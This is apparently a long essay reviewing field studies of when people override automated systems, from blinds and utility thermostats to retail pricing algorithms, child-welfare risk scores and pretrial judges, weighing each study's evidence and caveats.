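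There is little independent evidence for this last step. Most accounts of the cord come from Toyota itself or from consultants and enthusiasts. The best-known figures are from a BBC report quoted by Lean Blog (2007). Workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while those at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled it twice a week. The BBC attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. But according to the training company Gemba Academy, Toyota's virtual tour of the Kentucky plant put the figure at 5,000 pulls a day. That is more than ten times the BBC's figure, so the counts probably come from different periods or cover different things.

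Neither count measures how many pulls caught a real defect or led to a new standard. A team that solves a problem for good should need the cord less often for it, so a high count can mean either that workers feel free to speak up or that nobody is fixing the causes. Taiichi Ohno, one of the creators of Toyota's production system, said that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad.

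The closest independent evidence concerns broader changes than a cord. Patterson, West and Wall (2004), in *Integrated manufacturing, empowerment, and company performance*, studied 80 manufacturing companies and found that those that gave workers richer jobs and more skills later performed better. This is consistent with Toyota's account, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a cord, and well-run companies may do many other things right.

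### Blinds, lights and the people under them

The occupants of an automated building usually have other work to do and haven't learned how the system operates. Its designers typically want to save energy, while the occupants want to see their screens and stay comfortable. According to the trade magazine Building, early automated blinds bypassed the occupants to keep them from interfering with the energy strategy.

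Designers automate blinds because people lower them against glare or heat and rarely raise them once the sun has moved, so they sit behind closed blinds with the lights on. In *Monitoring manual control of electric lighting and blinds*, Reinhart and Voss (2003) monitored ten German offices from March to December 2000. The outside blinds moved automatically, but occupants could override them. The occupants accepted automatic opening more readily than automatic closing. They all used the blinds to block direct sunlight above a fairly low intensity, and each person's habits stayed the same throughout the study.

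These findings suggest letting occupants close the blinds and having the automated system reopen them. People notice glare at once and can close the blinds themselves, but they forget to open them again, and they accept automatic opening more readily than any other automatic movement. Ten offices are too few to settle the matter, and a building with serious overheating might need the system to close the blinds as well.

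The number of overrides varies greatly between buildings. *Building automation and perceived control*, a field study of 40 Dutch offices, recorded 3,433 blind adjustments in five months, or 0.86 per office per day, which seems low for blinds that are supposed to follow the sun. People there could override the motorized blinds or switch off the automatic mode. In another building, which had self-tinting windows, people overrode the system in only 14 of 328 meetings over six months, not counting demonstrations. That may mean the tinting worked well, but people will also put up with more in an hour-long meeting than at their own desks every day.

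*Office Worker Response to an Automated Venetian Blind and Electric Lighting System* (1998) reports a small pilot in which most of the 14 office workers were satisfied and few complained. To improve the system's design, the researchers also looked at how the workers modified it.

Swiss researchers compared an ordinary automatic system with one that adapted to its users. After four weeks, 25% of users rejected the ordinary system, but only 5% rejected the adaptive one. Automatic control used 26% less energy than a manual system, and adapting to users didn't reduce the saving. This is some of the most direct evidence that a system can learn from its users and still serve its original purpose. However, each room could have its own configuration, which is much easier than adapting one ordering system to five warehouses.

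### What an override costs in energy

In other cases, the saving depends heavily on what people do. Reinhart (2004), in *Lightswitch-2002*, built a computer model of office lighting from habits that researchers had observed in several countries. He then simulated a private, south-facing office in Toronto with four types of user. With manual controls, the lights used between 10 and 39 kilowatt-hours per square meter a year, depending only on the type of user.

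In a simulation, a light sensor that dims the lamps when there is enough daylight saved 60% with some users and nothing with others, depending on whether they reliably switched the dimmed lamps off when they left. A user who opened the blinds every morning could use more electricity than one who never opened them, because in a bright room she didn't notice that the dimmed lamps were still on and left them on into the night.

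In this example, she hasn't overridden anything and every part of the system has worked as intended, but she can't see what the automation is doing. A small indicator light by the door might save more energy than taking away her switch. The result comes from a simulation, though, and Reinhart warned that the model doesn't carry over to open-plan offices, where people have no sense of personal control over their surroundings.

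### Controls that do nothing

Surveys of building occupants tend to find that people want individual control, but a survey taken at one moment can't easily show that control makes them comfortable, as many architects and engineers conclude. Someone who can open a window usually sits next to it, and may also have more daylight, a better view and a private office, which could also affect their comfort. Even if control does increase comfort, the reason might be that people choose a better temperature or that they like knowing they can change it.

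Dummy thermostats offer a way to separate these two explanations, because they give people a feeling of control but no actual power over the temperature. Building managers install them in some offices in the hope that people who can turn a dial will complain less. If the feeling of control were enough, people with a dummy should be as comfortable as people with a working thermostat, and more comfortable than people with none.

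A drop in complaints wouldn't show this, because an employee who turns the dial, stays cold and gives up will also stop complaining. She may bring in an electric heater, which uses more energy than a working thermostat would have. A proper test would compare comfort and energy use in similar rooms with real thermostats, dummies and no thermostats. It would run long enough for people to find out whether the dial worked, since a dummy might do well in the first week but fail by the third month.

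Research on work also has trouble separating the feeling of control from actual control. Wall, Wood and Leach's chapter in Cooper and Robertson reviews studies of "psychological empowerment", which means feeling competent, free to choose, effective and engaged in something meaningful. Among about 100 work teams, leaders rated those that felt more empowered as more productive. But in a study of 337 service employees, only feeling competent was related to supervisors' ratings of performance after the researchers accounted for the other three feelings, which were not separately related to the ratings, even feeling free to choose.

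All of these studies measured people at a single point in time, so good performance may have produced the feeling of control. The standard questionnaire also measures the feeling of choice with items adapted from an older questionnaire about how much autonomy a job really offers, and some of the questions are almost identical. An employee with a convincing dummy control would give the same answers as one with real authority. Wall, Wood and Leach therefore call for independent measures of the authority people have. The machine studies are stronger on this point because operators can restart a robot only if they have actual control over it.

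### Thermostats that a utility adjusts

In millions of American homes, an electricity utility can now override the resident's thermostat setting. On hot afternoons, the utility raises the temperature setting by a few degrees so that the air conditioner uses less power. Customers get a payment for taking part and can normally turn the setting back whenever they like.

The Sacramento utility SMUD runs one of these programs, with 28,306 ordinary participants in 2025. *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* (Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty, 2026) reports that the average home saved 0.74 kilowatts during an event, about a quarter of what it would have used. The saving shrinks as an event goes on, and in four-hour events in 2024 it fell from 1.32 kilowatts in the best hour to 0.34 in the worst. This happens because the house warms up to the new setting and the air conditioner starts again, and because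 people get too hot and override the setting.

*Beyond Automation* (Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at overrides in 63 Californian homes over 54 events. People who overrode the utility tended to set the temperature about a degree Fahrenheit lower than it had been before the event. For example, if the utility raised a home's setting from 75 to 78 degrees, the resident might override it and choose 74. The air conditioner would then work harder for a while than if the utility had not intervened, at a time when power is scarce.

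Some utilities cool homes in advance to make the heat easier to bear. Bourg and colleagues found slightly more overrides on days with precooling than on days without it. Residents said in interviews that they were more sensitive to the temperature after precooling, and one complained of an unusually large swing. The sample was small, but the utilities had assumed that precooling reduces overrides and had not compared days with and without it.

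In spring 2025, the researchers also tried adjusting the thermostats every hour to follow the price of electricity. Residents received up to seven notifications during a single event, and no thermostat completed all the adjustments on any test day. The hourly changes matched prices more closely, but the researchers think the frequent notifications wore out residents' tolerance.

Estimates of the savings lost to overrides vary widely. Bourg and colleagues cite a study of California's 2019 season in which people opted out 14.8% of the time, reducing the total saving by the same proportion. A February 2026 announcement on Business Wire reported an average participation rate of 73% for more than 143,000 ecobee thermostats, so over a quarter did not take part. Other estimates put the loss at nearly half of the potential saving. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior* warns that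 planners who ignore overrides could significantly overestimate such programs' value to the grid.

Low override rates also need some caution, because utilities remove customers who override often. Customers also leave of their own accord, which is the only permanent way to override the program. Parks Associates (2025), a market research firm, estimated that about 4 million American households with smart thermostats were in such a program and another 2.7 million had left one. So about 40% of those who ever joined had left, though some will have moved house or changed supplier.

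Some adjustments fail without anyone deciding that they should. In the Californian study, many of the thermostats that didn't adjust when the utility signalled belonged to people who operated them by hand. One resident routinely switched the device off when they didn't need cooling. None of the people interviewed about the first brand of thermostat had seen the notices announcing an event, so they couldn't have meant to resist it.

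Each time a resident overrides the thermostat, the utility saves less power, but the resident may be right to override, for instance because a sick relative is staying in the house. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, a study of about 5,000 households, found that temperature, the type of housing and people's earlier overrides influenced whether they overrode. Heat is a good reason to override, while the influence of earlier overrides might reflect either habit or a house that always gets too hot.

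The right to override probably also helps to recruit people, as the right to adjust a forecast did in the laboratory. SMUD's customers were mostly satisfied, and only 6% of the ordinary participants said they were unlikely to stay. But all of them could override, so their answers don't show how many would have joined without that right. One of the two brands in the Californian study had a feature that let the utility block overrides, but the researchers chose not to use it.

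A utility can also make overriding more expensive instead of impossible. Several hundred SMUD customers paid an extra 50 cents per kilowatt-hour during events in return for slightly cheaper power the rest of the summer. They saved about a third more than the others, and about twice as much in the fourth hour. However, SMUD had mainly recruited customers who would save money on this tariff without changing their habits. Liddell and colleagues want a randomized trial before they attribute the extra savings to the price.

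SMUD has also tried to adapt the program to individual homes. For one event in 2025, it used each customer's record to decide how long to adjust the thermostat. A customer who had saved power for two hours in the past but not for a third went into a two-hour group. The utility hoped that starting groups at different times would make the saving steadier. It did, but the saving averaged only 0.61 kilowatts, compared with 0.80 for customers managed as usual. The saving in the lowest hour, which matters most to the utility's planners, was 0.50 kilowatts for both sets of customers. The comparison is rough because the two sets may have differed in other ways.

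The records SMUD used show when a home stopped saving power but not why. Electricity meter readings look much the same whether a house is badly insulated or a resident turns the thermostat down. The first home may need insulation, while a shorter event would suit the second. To tell them apart, the utility would also have to look at the thermostat data or ask the residents.

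## Field experiments on managers who override pricing and stock algorithms

Retailers can estimate the effect of an override better than utilities can, because they sell the same product in many places at once. A utility can measure how much power a home used after an override, but not how much it would have used without one. A retailer can cancel managers' overrides in randomly chosen stores, let them stand in the others, and compare the profits.

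*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a trial of this kind at a chain selling replacement car parts. The chain had built a tool that flagged poorly performing parts for removal, to free up shelf space. It forecast demand for each part in each store from data such as product histories, local car registrations and the weather. The chain's merchants, who choose what the stores stock, could reject its recommendations. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), they did so more than half the time, and management wanted to know whether this was because they had better information or just out of pride.

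The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for parts in their growth stage, meaning those new to the market. The merchants did worse than the tool on mature and declining parts, which made up the vast majority.

Differences in the amount of past data can explain much of this pattern. Car parts sell slowly, and the chain turns over its stock only about once a year, so a few months of sales in one store are weak evidence of demand. For a mature part, the tool can use a long sales history, which no merchant could remember for thousands of parts. A new part has no such history. Most of its early sales also go through dealerships, because owners take cars under warranty there, and dealerships buy from the original manufacturer. The manufacturers therefore learn about demand before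 the chain does, and the researchers found in interviews that merchants and suppliers talk about demand all the time.

The merchants' local knowledge seems to explain this result, but the trial doesn't prove it. Every override kept a part that the tool would have removed. A tool that relies on past sales may remove new parts too readily, and a simple rule against removing them might have earned as much as the merchants' judgment. Because the trial tested only parts that the merchants wanted to keep, it can't show whether they were good at choosing among the new ones.

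### Adjusting the forecast instead of the decision

A later experiment at a US car-parts chain provides better evidence. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele let merchants change the demand forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, which then calculated stock levels from the revised forecasts. Profit was 4.92% higher on average than with automation alone.

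Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's *Web Appendix* also gives a condition for when such adjustments make forecasts more accurate. Let ε be the error in the algorithm's forecast and η the merchant's change to it. The error afterwards is ε + η, and its variance, a measure of how widely the errors spread, is:

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

var(η) can't be negative, so changing forecasts adds noise unless merchants change every forecast by the same amount. The covariance, cov(ε, η), is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The adjustments reduce the spread only if the covariance is below −½ var(η).

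A merchant can therefore have real knowledge and still make the forecasts worse. Suppose the forecast for one part is 10 units too high and the forecast for another is exactly right. She fully corrects the first forecast using information from a supplier, but she also moves the second by 12 units on a hunch. The total squared error rises from 100 to 144.

In the experiment, the merchants met the condition. Their changes added 2,361 to the variance, but the covariance, which counts twice, was −2,065, so the variance fell by 1,768 overall. The average change was only 0.32, so the merchants weren't just raising or lowering every forecast, which a programmer could have done. The mean squared error fell from about 6.0 to 2.4 for growth-stage parts but hardly changed for established parts. Only 521 of the 17,476 products were in the growth stage, so the size of that improvement is uncertain, but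 the improvement fits the result from 2020 and suggests that the merchants knew something about new parts.

Most of the extra profit came from a small part of the range. Kesavan and colleagues sorted the products into tenths by the gross margin each had earned the previous year. The top tenth produced 66% of the total gain, and the top two tenths together 97%. In three of the lower tenths, the merchants' adjustments reduced profit. Yet among established products, merchants changed about four forecasts in five, whether or not the product earned much. If they had adjusted only the top three tenths, the gain would have been about 7% larger, with far less work. This estimate depends on choosing the groups after seeing the results, so a new trial might well find a smaller advantage.

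Merchants may have done better in the later experiment because they contributed what they knew about demand and left the algorithm to weigh it against costs and stock. In the 2020 trial, they replaced the algorithm's whole decision. But the experiments also tested different kinds of decision, and neither compared both kinds of intervention on the same products.

### One discount for every country

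Merchants at the car-parts chain knew things that were missing from the data. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, managers may know more about trends than the algorithm but use less information about each country. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested the effect of these managers' overrides.

Zalando's algorithm forecasts weekly demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts, then picks a discount between 0% and 70%. *Category managers*, who each look after one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it only with a lower price. At the time, their discounts accounted for about 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

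The managers follow fashion closely and may notice a trend before it shows up in sales. However, they always propose the same discount for a product in every country. An average category contains about 39,000 products, so pricing each one separately for each country would be far too much work.

Suppose a boot sells well in Finland and badly in Italy. The algorithm might leave the Finnish price alone and offer 30% off in Italy. A manager worried about unsold boots might set 40% in both countries, and Zalando would lose revenue on boots that Finns would have bought at full price. The manager may still be right that the boot is going out of fashion. She has local knowledge about the product, but the algorithm adapts better to each country. When the researchers blocked managers' discounts, prices for the same product varied more between countries.

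The researchers used Zalando's existing forecasts to predict the quality of each override. They compared the expected profit margin at the manager's price with that at the algorithm's price, and ranked the overrides by the difference.

These forecasts can favor the manager's price over the algorithm's because the algorithm must stay within guardrails that a manager can exceed, such as a maximum discount and a limit on how much a price can change from one week to the next. These guardrails reduce the damage from a bad forecast, but they can also rule out a discount that would have paid off. Huelden and colleagues believe this explains why some overrides did well, though they didn't test the explanation directly.

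Their 12-country experiment covered about 32,000 products for 15 days and included only overrides in the lower half of the ranking. The researchers blocked these overrides for a randomly chosen group of products and allowed them for the rest. In the eight-country experiment, which covered about 650,000 products for 13 days, they blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its rank. The table shows the effects of blocking, with approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

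| Experiment and products | Effect on revenue | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 countries, overrides predicted to do badly | −60% (−64 to −57) | +237% (+178 to +295) |
| Eight countries, whole range | −4% (−8 to +1) | −4% (−9 to +2) |
| Eight countries, all products with overrides | −38% (−46 to −30) | −13% (−29 to +4) |
| Eight countries, better-ranked half of overrides | −51% (−62 to −41) | −32% (−54 to −11) |
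| Eight countries, worse-ranked half of overrides | −21% (−28 to −14) | +11% (−9 to +30) |

Blocking the better-ranked half of managers' overrides cost Zalando about a third of its profit on those products. Blocking all overrides had no reliable effect on profit, probably because good and bad ones partly canceled out. The drop in revenue was clear for products with overrides, but not for the whole range.

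The 237% figure is weaker evidence than it looks that the other overrides did harm. It is so large partly because the baseline profit was small. When the researchers split those products into two groups, one group would have made a loss with the managers' discounts. In the eight-country experiment, the worse-ranked half contained the same kind of override, but blocking raised profit by only 11%, which could be chance.

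Both experiments were also short. Managers often discount a product because there is too much of it in stock, and two weeks of profits can't show whether an unsold coat later sold at full price or needed an even larger discount at the end of the season.

### Old habits at Zara

Managers also override algorithms out of habit. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied a tool that recommended clearance prices for the fashion chain Zara. The tool increased clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot in two countries. Zara then introduced it more widely but let each country's managers make the final decision.

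In the winter 2010 sales, managers followed 61.0% of the pricing tool's recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46.4% in countries where a franchise owned them. Managers often cut prices that the tool recommended leaving unchanged. A conflict of interest is unlikely to explain this, because their pay depended on revenue, which the tool was designed to maximize.

Before the tool arrived, managers had divided the remaining stock by the current rate of sales to see how long it would last. If it would last beyond the end of the sale period, they cut the price. This can reduce revenue. If 80 out of 100 coats would sell at €50 and all 100 would sell at €35, clearing the stock brings in €3,500 instead of €4,000.

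In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week that the stock would last was associated with a 2.3% increase in the probability that a manager departed from the recommendation, and each extra price the manager had to set was associated with a 6.8% increase. Managers had long dealt with heavy workloads by merging price categories, and they apparently kept doing so. Franchise managers, if anything, followed the tool more when they had more prices to set.

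A large stock and a heavy workload are not local knowledge. The weekly reports included the stock figures, and being busy is no reason to expect a lower price to bring in more revenue. The study was designed to explain the managers' overrides, not to measure what each one cost, so some of them may still have been right.

Zara let managers keep overriding the tool but changed the information they saw. It first showed them the revenue figure that the tool was maximizing, but this had no significant effect. It then added a reference point that made the figure easier to interpret, and the two changes together raised franchise managers' adherence by 9.5 percentage points. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report that overall revenue also rose. A company may therefore be able to prevent some bad overrides while still letting managers override the tool.

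### Local discretion against better central prices

The value of *discretion*, the authority to depart from what a rule or an algorithm recommends, also depends on how good the recommendation is. *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, by Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin, examines an American lender that offered car loans through dealerships. The lender set a rate for each loan based on factors such as the borrower's credit record, and the dealer could negotiate a different rate within limits. Dealers usually charged more than the lender's rate and kept the difference.

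The researchers estimated how likely each customer was to accept a loan at different rates, and used these estimates to calculate what the lender would have earned under other ways of pricing. Without negotiation, profit would have been 9% to 11% lower, depending on how they reconstructed the list prices. The dealers were apparently good at judging what a customer would pay. They did less well with the riskiest borrowers, for whom the lender's own rates would have earned slightly more.

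But if the lender had used its data to calculate the most profitable rate for each loan, and had allowed no negotiation, profit would have been about 20% higher than it was. Adding the dealers' discretion to these rates would have raised the gain by only another 0.65 percentage points. Phillips told Columbia Business School's *Dealing in Data* (2014) that negotiation adds much less value once a company uses data to set its prices well.

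These are estimates from a model, since the lender didn't run an experiment. As a check, Phillips and colleagues applied the method to an online lender that allowed no negotiation and, as expected, found no sign of local price adjustments. The figure of 0.65 is weaker evidence, because they calculated it by adding the dealers' past adjustments to the new rates, up to a limit. Dealers would probably have adjusted a better starting price differently, so the figure doesn't show how much skilled dealers could still have contributed.

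A more profitable rate may also be worse for the borrower. In the year the researchers used for testing, the optimized rates averaged 7.72%, compared with 6.75% for the rates dealers actually offered. But discretion also has risks for borrowers, and lenders have faced class-action lawsuits claiming that it led to discrimination.

### What is left for the person

The lending study and the Zalando experiments weaken an assumption behind much of the case for intervention, that algorithms apply general rules and people are the ones who adapt to local conditions. An algorithm with enough data can set a separate price for every product in every country, or for every borrower. It can even imitate a particular person's judgment. Huelden and colleagues cite a field experiment in which Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built automated versions of salespeople from their past pricing decisions, and the automated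 recommendations increased profits.

People still have an advantage when they know something that nobody has recorded, but it may not last. After a new car part has built up a few years of sales history, the merchant's conversations with suppliers may add little. A company could also feed suppliers' sales figures to the tool, just as the warehouse could connect its software to road reports.

People may also misjudge how much their knowledge matters. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found in three experiments that people tend to take a fixed average of their own prediction and the algorithm's. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarizes the work, explains that this keeps them too close to the algorithm when they know something important and moves them too far from it when they don't. Suppose warehouse software forecasts sales of 100 cans of paint,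 but the manager expects to sell 20 because her main customer has just closed. If she always takes the midpoint, she will order 60. Telling people which inputs the algorithm uses reduced the problem, presumably because they could then see whether it already included their information.

Human checks can still be useful when central data improves, because people without private information can sometimes catch an algorithm's mistakes. The same introduction describes a field experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which people and algorithms evaluated loan applications together. The combination did better than either alone in all four versions of the experiment. It gained most when people took inconsistencies in the algorithm's output as a sign that its recommendation was flawed.

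Another task that remains is to decide what the algorithm should aim for. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, describe a newer Zalando system for sales campaigns. For each product, it chooses the discount that maximizes:

long-term profit + α × revenue during the sale

The system calculates the results for several values of α so that managers can compare them before choosing one. If they choose 0.2, the system will give up as much as 20 cents of long-term profit for an extra euro of revenue now. Managers can still intervene by hand in unforeseen circumstances, such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

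In 23 tests across 12 countries, the new system earned 6% more profit than the earlier mix of algorithmic and manual pricing, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 11.0%. Revenue didn't change significantly. The tests compared two whole pricing processes, so they don't isolate the effect of taking decisions away from people. The new system also forecast demand by the day instead of by the week, and it targeted profit and revenue directly, while the old process targeted an average discount.

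Choosing α gives managers control over the balance for a whole campaign, but little control over any one product. If a manager hears that a certain boot is about to go out of fashion, she can't account for this by changing α, because that would affect thousands of other products too. She would need a way to adjust the forecast for that boot, as the car-parts merchants could.

### Permission for some overrides only

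If a company can predict which overrides will do badly, it can block those and keep the rest. Huelden and colleagues recommend this for Zalando. Such a filter raises the share of overrides that correct a mistake, even if managers become no more skilled. It also needs no new technology, because the company already has the forecasts.

The eight-country experiment supports the filter more strongly as an alternative to full automation than as an alternative to full discretion. There is good evidence that the better-ranked overrides, which full automation would eliminate, raised profit. But the experiment didn't establish that the worse-ranked ones reduced profit, so the case for blocking them rests mainly on the 12-country experiment.

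A filter also reduces managers' control, since the machine's forecast now determines whether they may overrule the machine. The managers at Zalando didn't know about the experiments, which was sensible in a short trial because knowing might have changed how they set discounts. Secretly blocking their overrides as a permanent policy would be like giving them a dummy thermostat, except that they might also have to answer for the results.

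If the company told managers about the filter, they would know how much power they had. But they might then stop looking for products that need a discount, or learn to propose whatever passes the filter. They might also become less willing to accept the algorithm, since Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are more willing to use an algorithm they can adjust. A short trial probably wouldn't settle this, because local managers in a field experiment at a pharmacy chain began to use their new authority to set prices only after two months, according to *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*.

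A more basic problem is that the filter lacks some of the manager's information. When the warehouse manager cancels an order because the road is closed, software without road data predicts a normal delivery and would rate her override as a mistake. Zalando's ranking worked on average for thousands of fairly routine discounts, but a filter could perform well on average and still block the rare override based on important news.

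Some forms of selective permission leave people with more control. The car-parts chain could let merchants overrule the tool on new parts and withdraw that permission as each part matures. Merchants would know in advance where they had authority, and nobody would have to score their individual decisions. But a merchant who heard that a supplier was about to discontinue an old part couldn't act on that information. A company could instead hold back a low-scoring override until the manager gives a reason or a colleague approves it. This takes more time but still allows managers to act on new information.

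Whichever rule it uses, the company has to keep checking it, because both the algorithm and the managers' knowledge will change. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarizes a theoretical analysis by Chen, Cohen, Miao and Wang, who point out that overrides change the demand data the algorithm uses to update its recommendations. If a filter blocks every low-scoring override, the company can't learn what those overrides would have achieved. It could let a small random share of them through, perhaps one in twenty. It would probably lose some money on these, but it would find out if managers had started to do better than the forecast predicts.

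## Overrides in public decisions, and what the law requires of them

A retailer can test its managers' overrides by blocking some at random and comparing profits, but a public agency usually can't run that experiment, because its decision may be whether to investigate a family for child abuse or keep someone in jail until trial. Researchers who study such decisions often have to look for situations in which chance created some of the conditions of an experiment, as a software fault in Pennsylvania did.

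### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. It uses county records on the family, such as earlier contact with child services and the courts, to predict how likely each child is to enter foster care or to be the subject of another report. The worker sees the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's foster-care score is 18 or more, the screen labels an investigation mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop the report.

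For some of these reports, the tool displayed the wrong score. Its live database queries returned zeros instead of the actual data, so a parent with several earlier cases could appear to have none. The county disclosed the fault, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used it to study whether staff followed the tool's score when it was wrong.

The researchers recalculated the scores from corrected data. Each report then had two scores, the one the worker had seen and the one the tool should have displayed. If workers had simply followed the score they saw, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score at the same rate, whatever the correct score was.

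The investigation rates differed a lot. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all reports labeled mandatory, but only 57% of those that the tool had labeled by mistake, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. The investigators' findings on their visits support the staff's judgment. Among the investigated reports in the 11 to 15 range, the county accepted for services more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

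However, the fault didn't affect families at random. It erased history, so it probably changed scores most for families with a lot of it. Staff could still read that history in the county's data system, and they knew what the caller had said, which the tool didn't use. A worker who never looked at the score would therefore have produced much the same pattern. The study is good evidence that staff had useful information of their own and acted on it, but it can't show that they noticed the scores were wrong.

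Staff changed their behavior when the tool arrived. They still investigated about 45% of reports overall, but the rate rose from 58% to 71% for reports that the correct score would have labeled mandatory. The displayed score can't easily explain the whole rise, because staff investigated these reports at about the same rate even when the displayed score was far too low.

Staff were also better at catching danger the tool had missed than at catching false alarms. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as those with correct scores. They may have been deliberately cautious, since overlooking an abused child is worse than making an unnecessary visit, though an investigation is hard on a family too.

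De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff had learned to read the records before the tool existed. They ask whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge raised the same question about plants that relied on the skills of former manual operators.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomized trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. They could look up a score from 1 to 20 for randomly chosen families, but not for the others. The trial covered 4,681 children and ran from November 2020 to March 2022. The teams didn't have to consult or follow the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

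The researchers measured the results with hospital records, which neither the teams nor the tool had used. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is only just statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.046).

When the teams had the score, they chose different families to investigate, but they did not investigate more families overall or high-scoring families more often. Investigators found existing injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it hadn't. The children the teams decided not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm afterwards, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognizing families they could safely leave alone.

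A score can help people who don't follow it. The tool summarized a family's history but had no information about the new allegation. The teams' notes suggest that, with the history already summarized, they paid more attention to what had changed in the family. A high score also predicts harm, but not how much of it a visit would prevent. The agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score within the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

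The trial compared people who had the tool with people who didn't, so it directly measured the value of the tool but not the value of being able to override it. Measuring that would have required a group in which the algorithm decided alone, which was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the algorithm would have done alone, and concluded that the teams with the tool probably did better. They also found no case for forcing teams to investigate every family above a certain score. These conclusions depend on more assumptions than the finding that injuries fell.

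The score may also have reduced a racial gap in investigations. Without it, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores, but with it the rates were about the same. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

### What college advisers know

In both child-welfare systems, staff could respond to a score only by deciding whether to investigate. Advisers at Georgia State University have more choice. When software alerts them that a student may drop out, they decide whether the student needs, for example, a different schedule, a talk with an instructor or career counseling. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) examined the records of five specially trained advisers who held 5,269 meetings with students.

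The researchers wanted to know whether the advisers used information that an algorithm didn't have. For example, an adviser might send only one of two students with the same grades, test scores and family income to career counseling. If such choices are related to how students with similar records later do, the adviser probably knew something that wasn't in the records. Five kinds of intervention showed this relationship, and the researchers estimate that two thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly based on such knowledge. The advisers' notes mention money problems, personal circumstances and career goals.

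Passing the test doesn't prove that the advice worked. An adviser who could see which students were struggling and sent them all to a counselor who did nothing for them would also pass. Schechtman and colleagues show mathematically that records of this kind alone can't establish expert targeting. They also had no access to the software's past predictions, so they used the student data that an algorithm could have drawn on.

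Separate evidence from a randomized trial indicates that the program as a whole helped. Students assigned to it had higher grades and were more likely to graduate within six years. But of the eleven universities in the trial, only Georgia State had significant gains. The other ten also had an alert system and advisers, so those two things aren't enough to produce such gains.

### Judges who overrule risk scores

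Much of the evidence that overrides do harm in public decisions comes from American courts. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial and on what conditions, which may include paying bail. Many judges get a recommendation and a risk score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or face a new arrest, but they can ignore both.

Judges are hard to compare with an algorithm because a judge who jails more people leaves fewer free to commit crimes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, therefore hold the release rate constant. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, they compare the misconduct of those 80 with that of the 80 the algorithm rates safest.

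The judge will have jailed some of the algorithm's 80, so nobody can observe what those people would have done if released. But in the city studied, cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore use what happened when lenient judges released a certain kind of defendant to estimate what would have happened if strict judges had done the same.

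On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10%, about six of the 62 judges, did better. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had much the same politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They apparently differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances than the other judges did, and less to demographic factors such as race. The other judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After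 hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they were more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants.

Overrides can increase detention on a large scale. From 2011, Kentucky recommended that judges release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without requiring money bail. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for these defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation.

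Kentucky's judges also overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants. Megan Stevenson, who has studied the state's reform, told The Intercept (2020) that judges took a moderate score to mean low risk if the defendant was white and higher risk if the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more, which widened the racial gap further.

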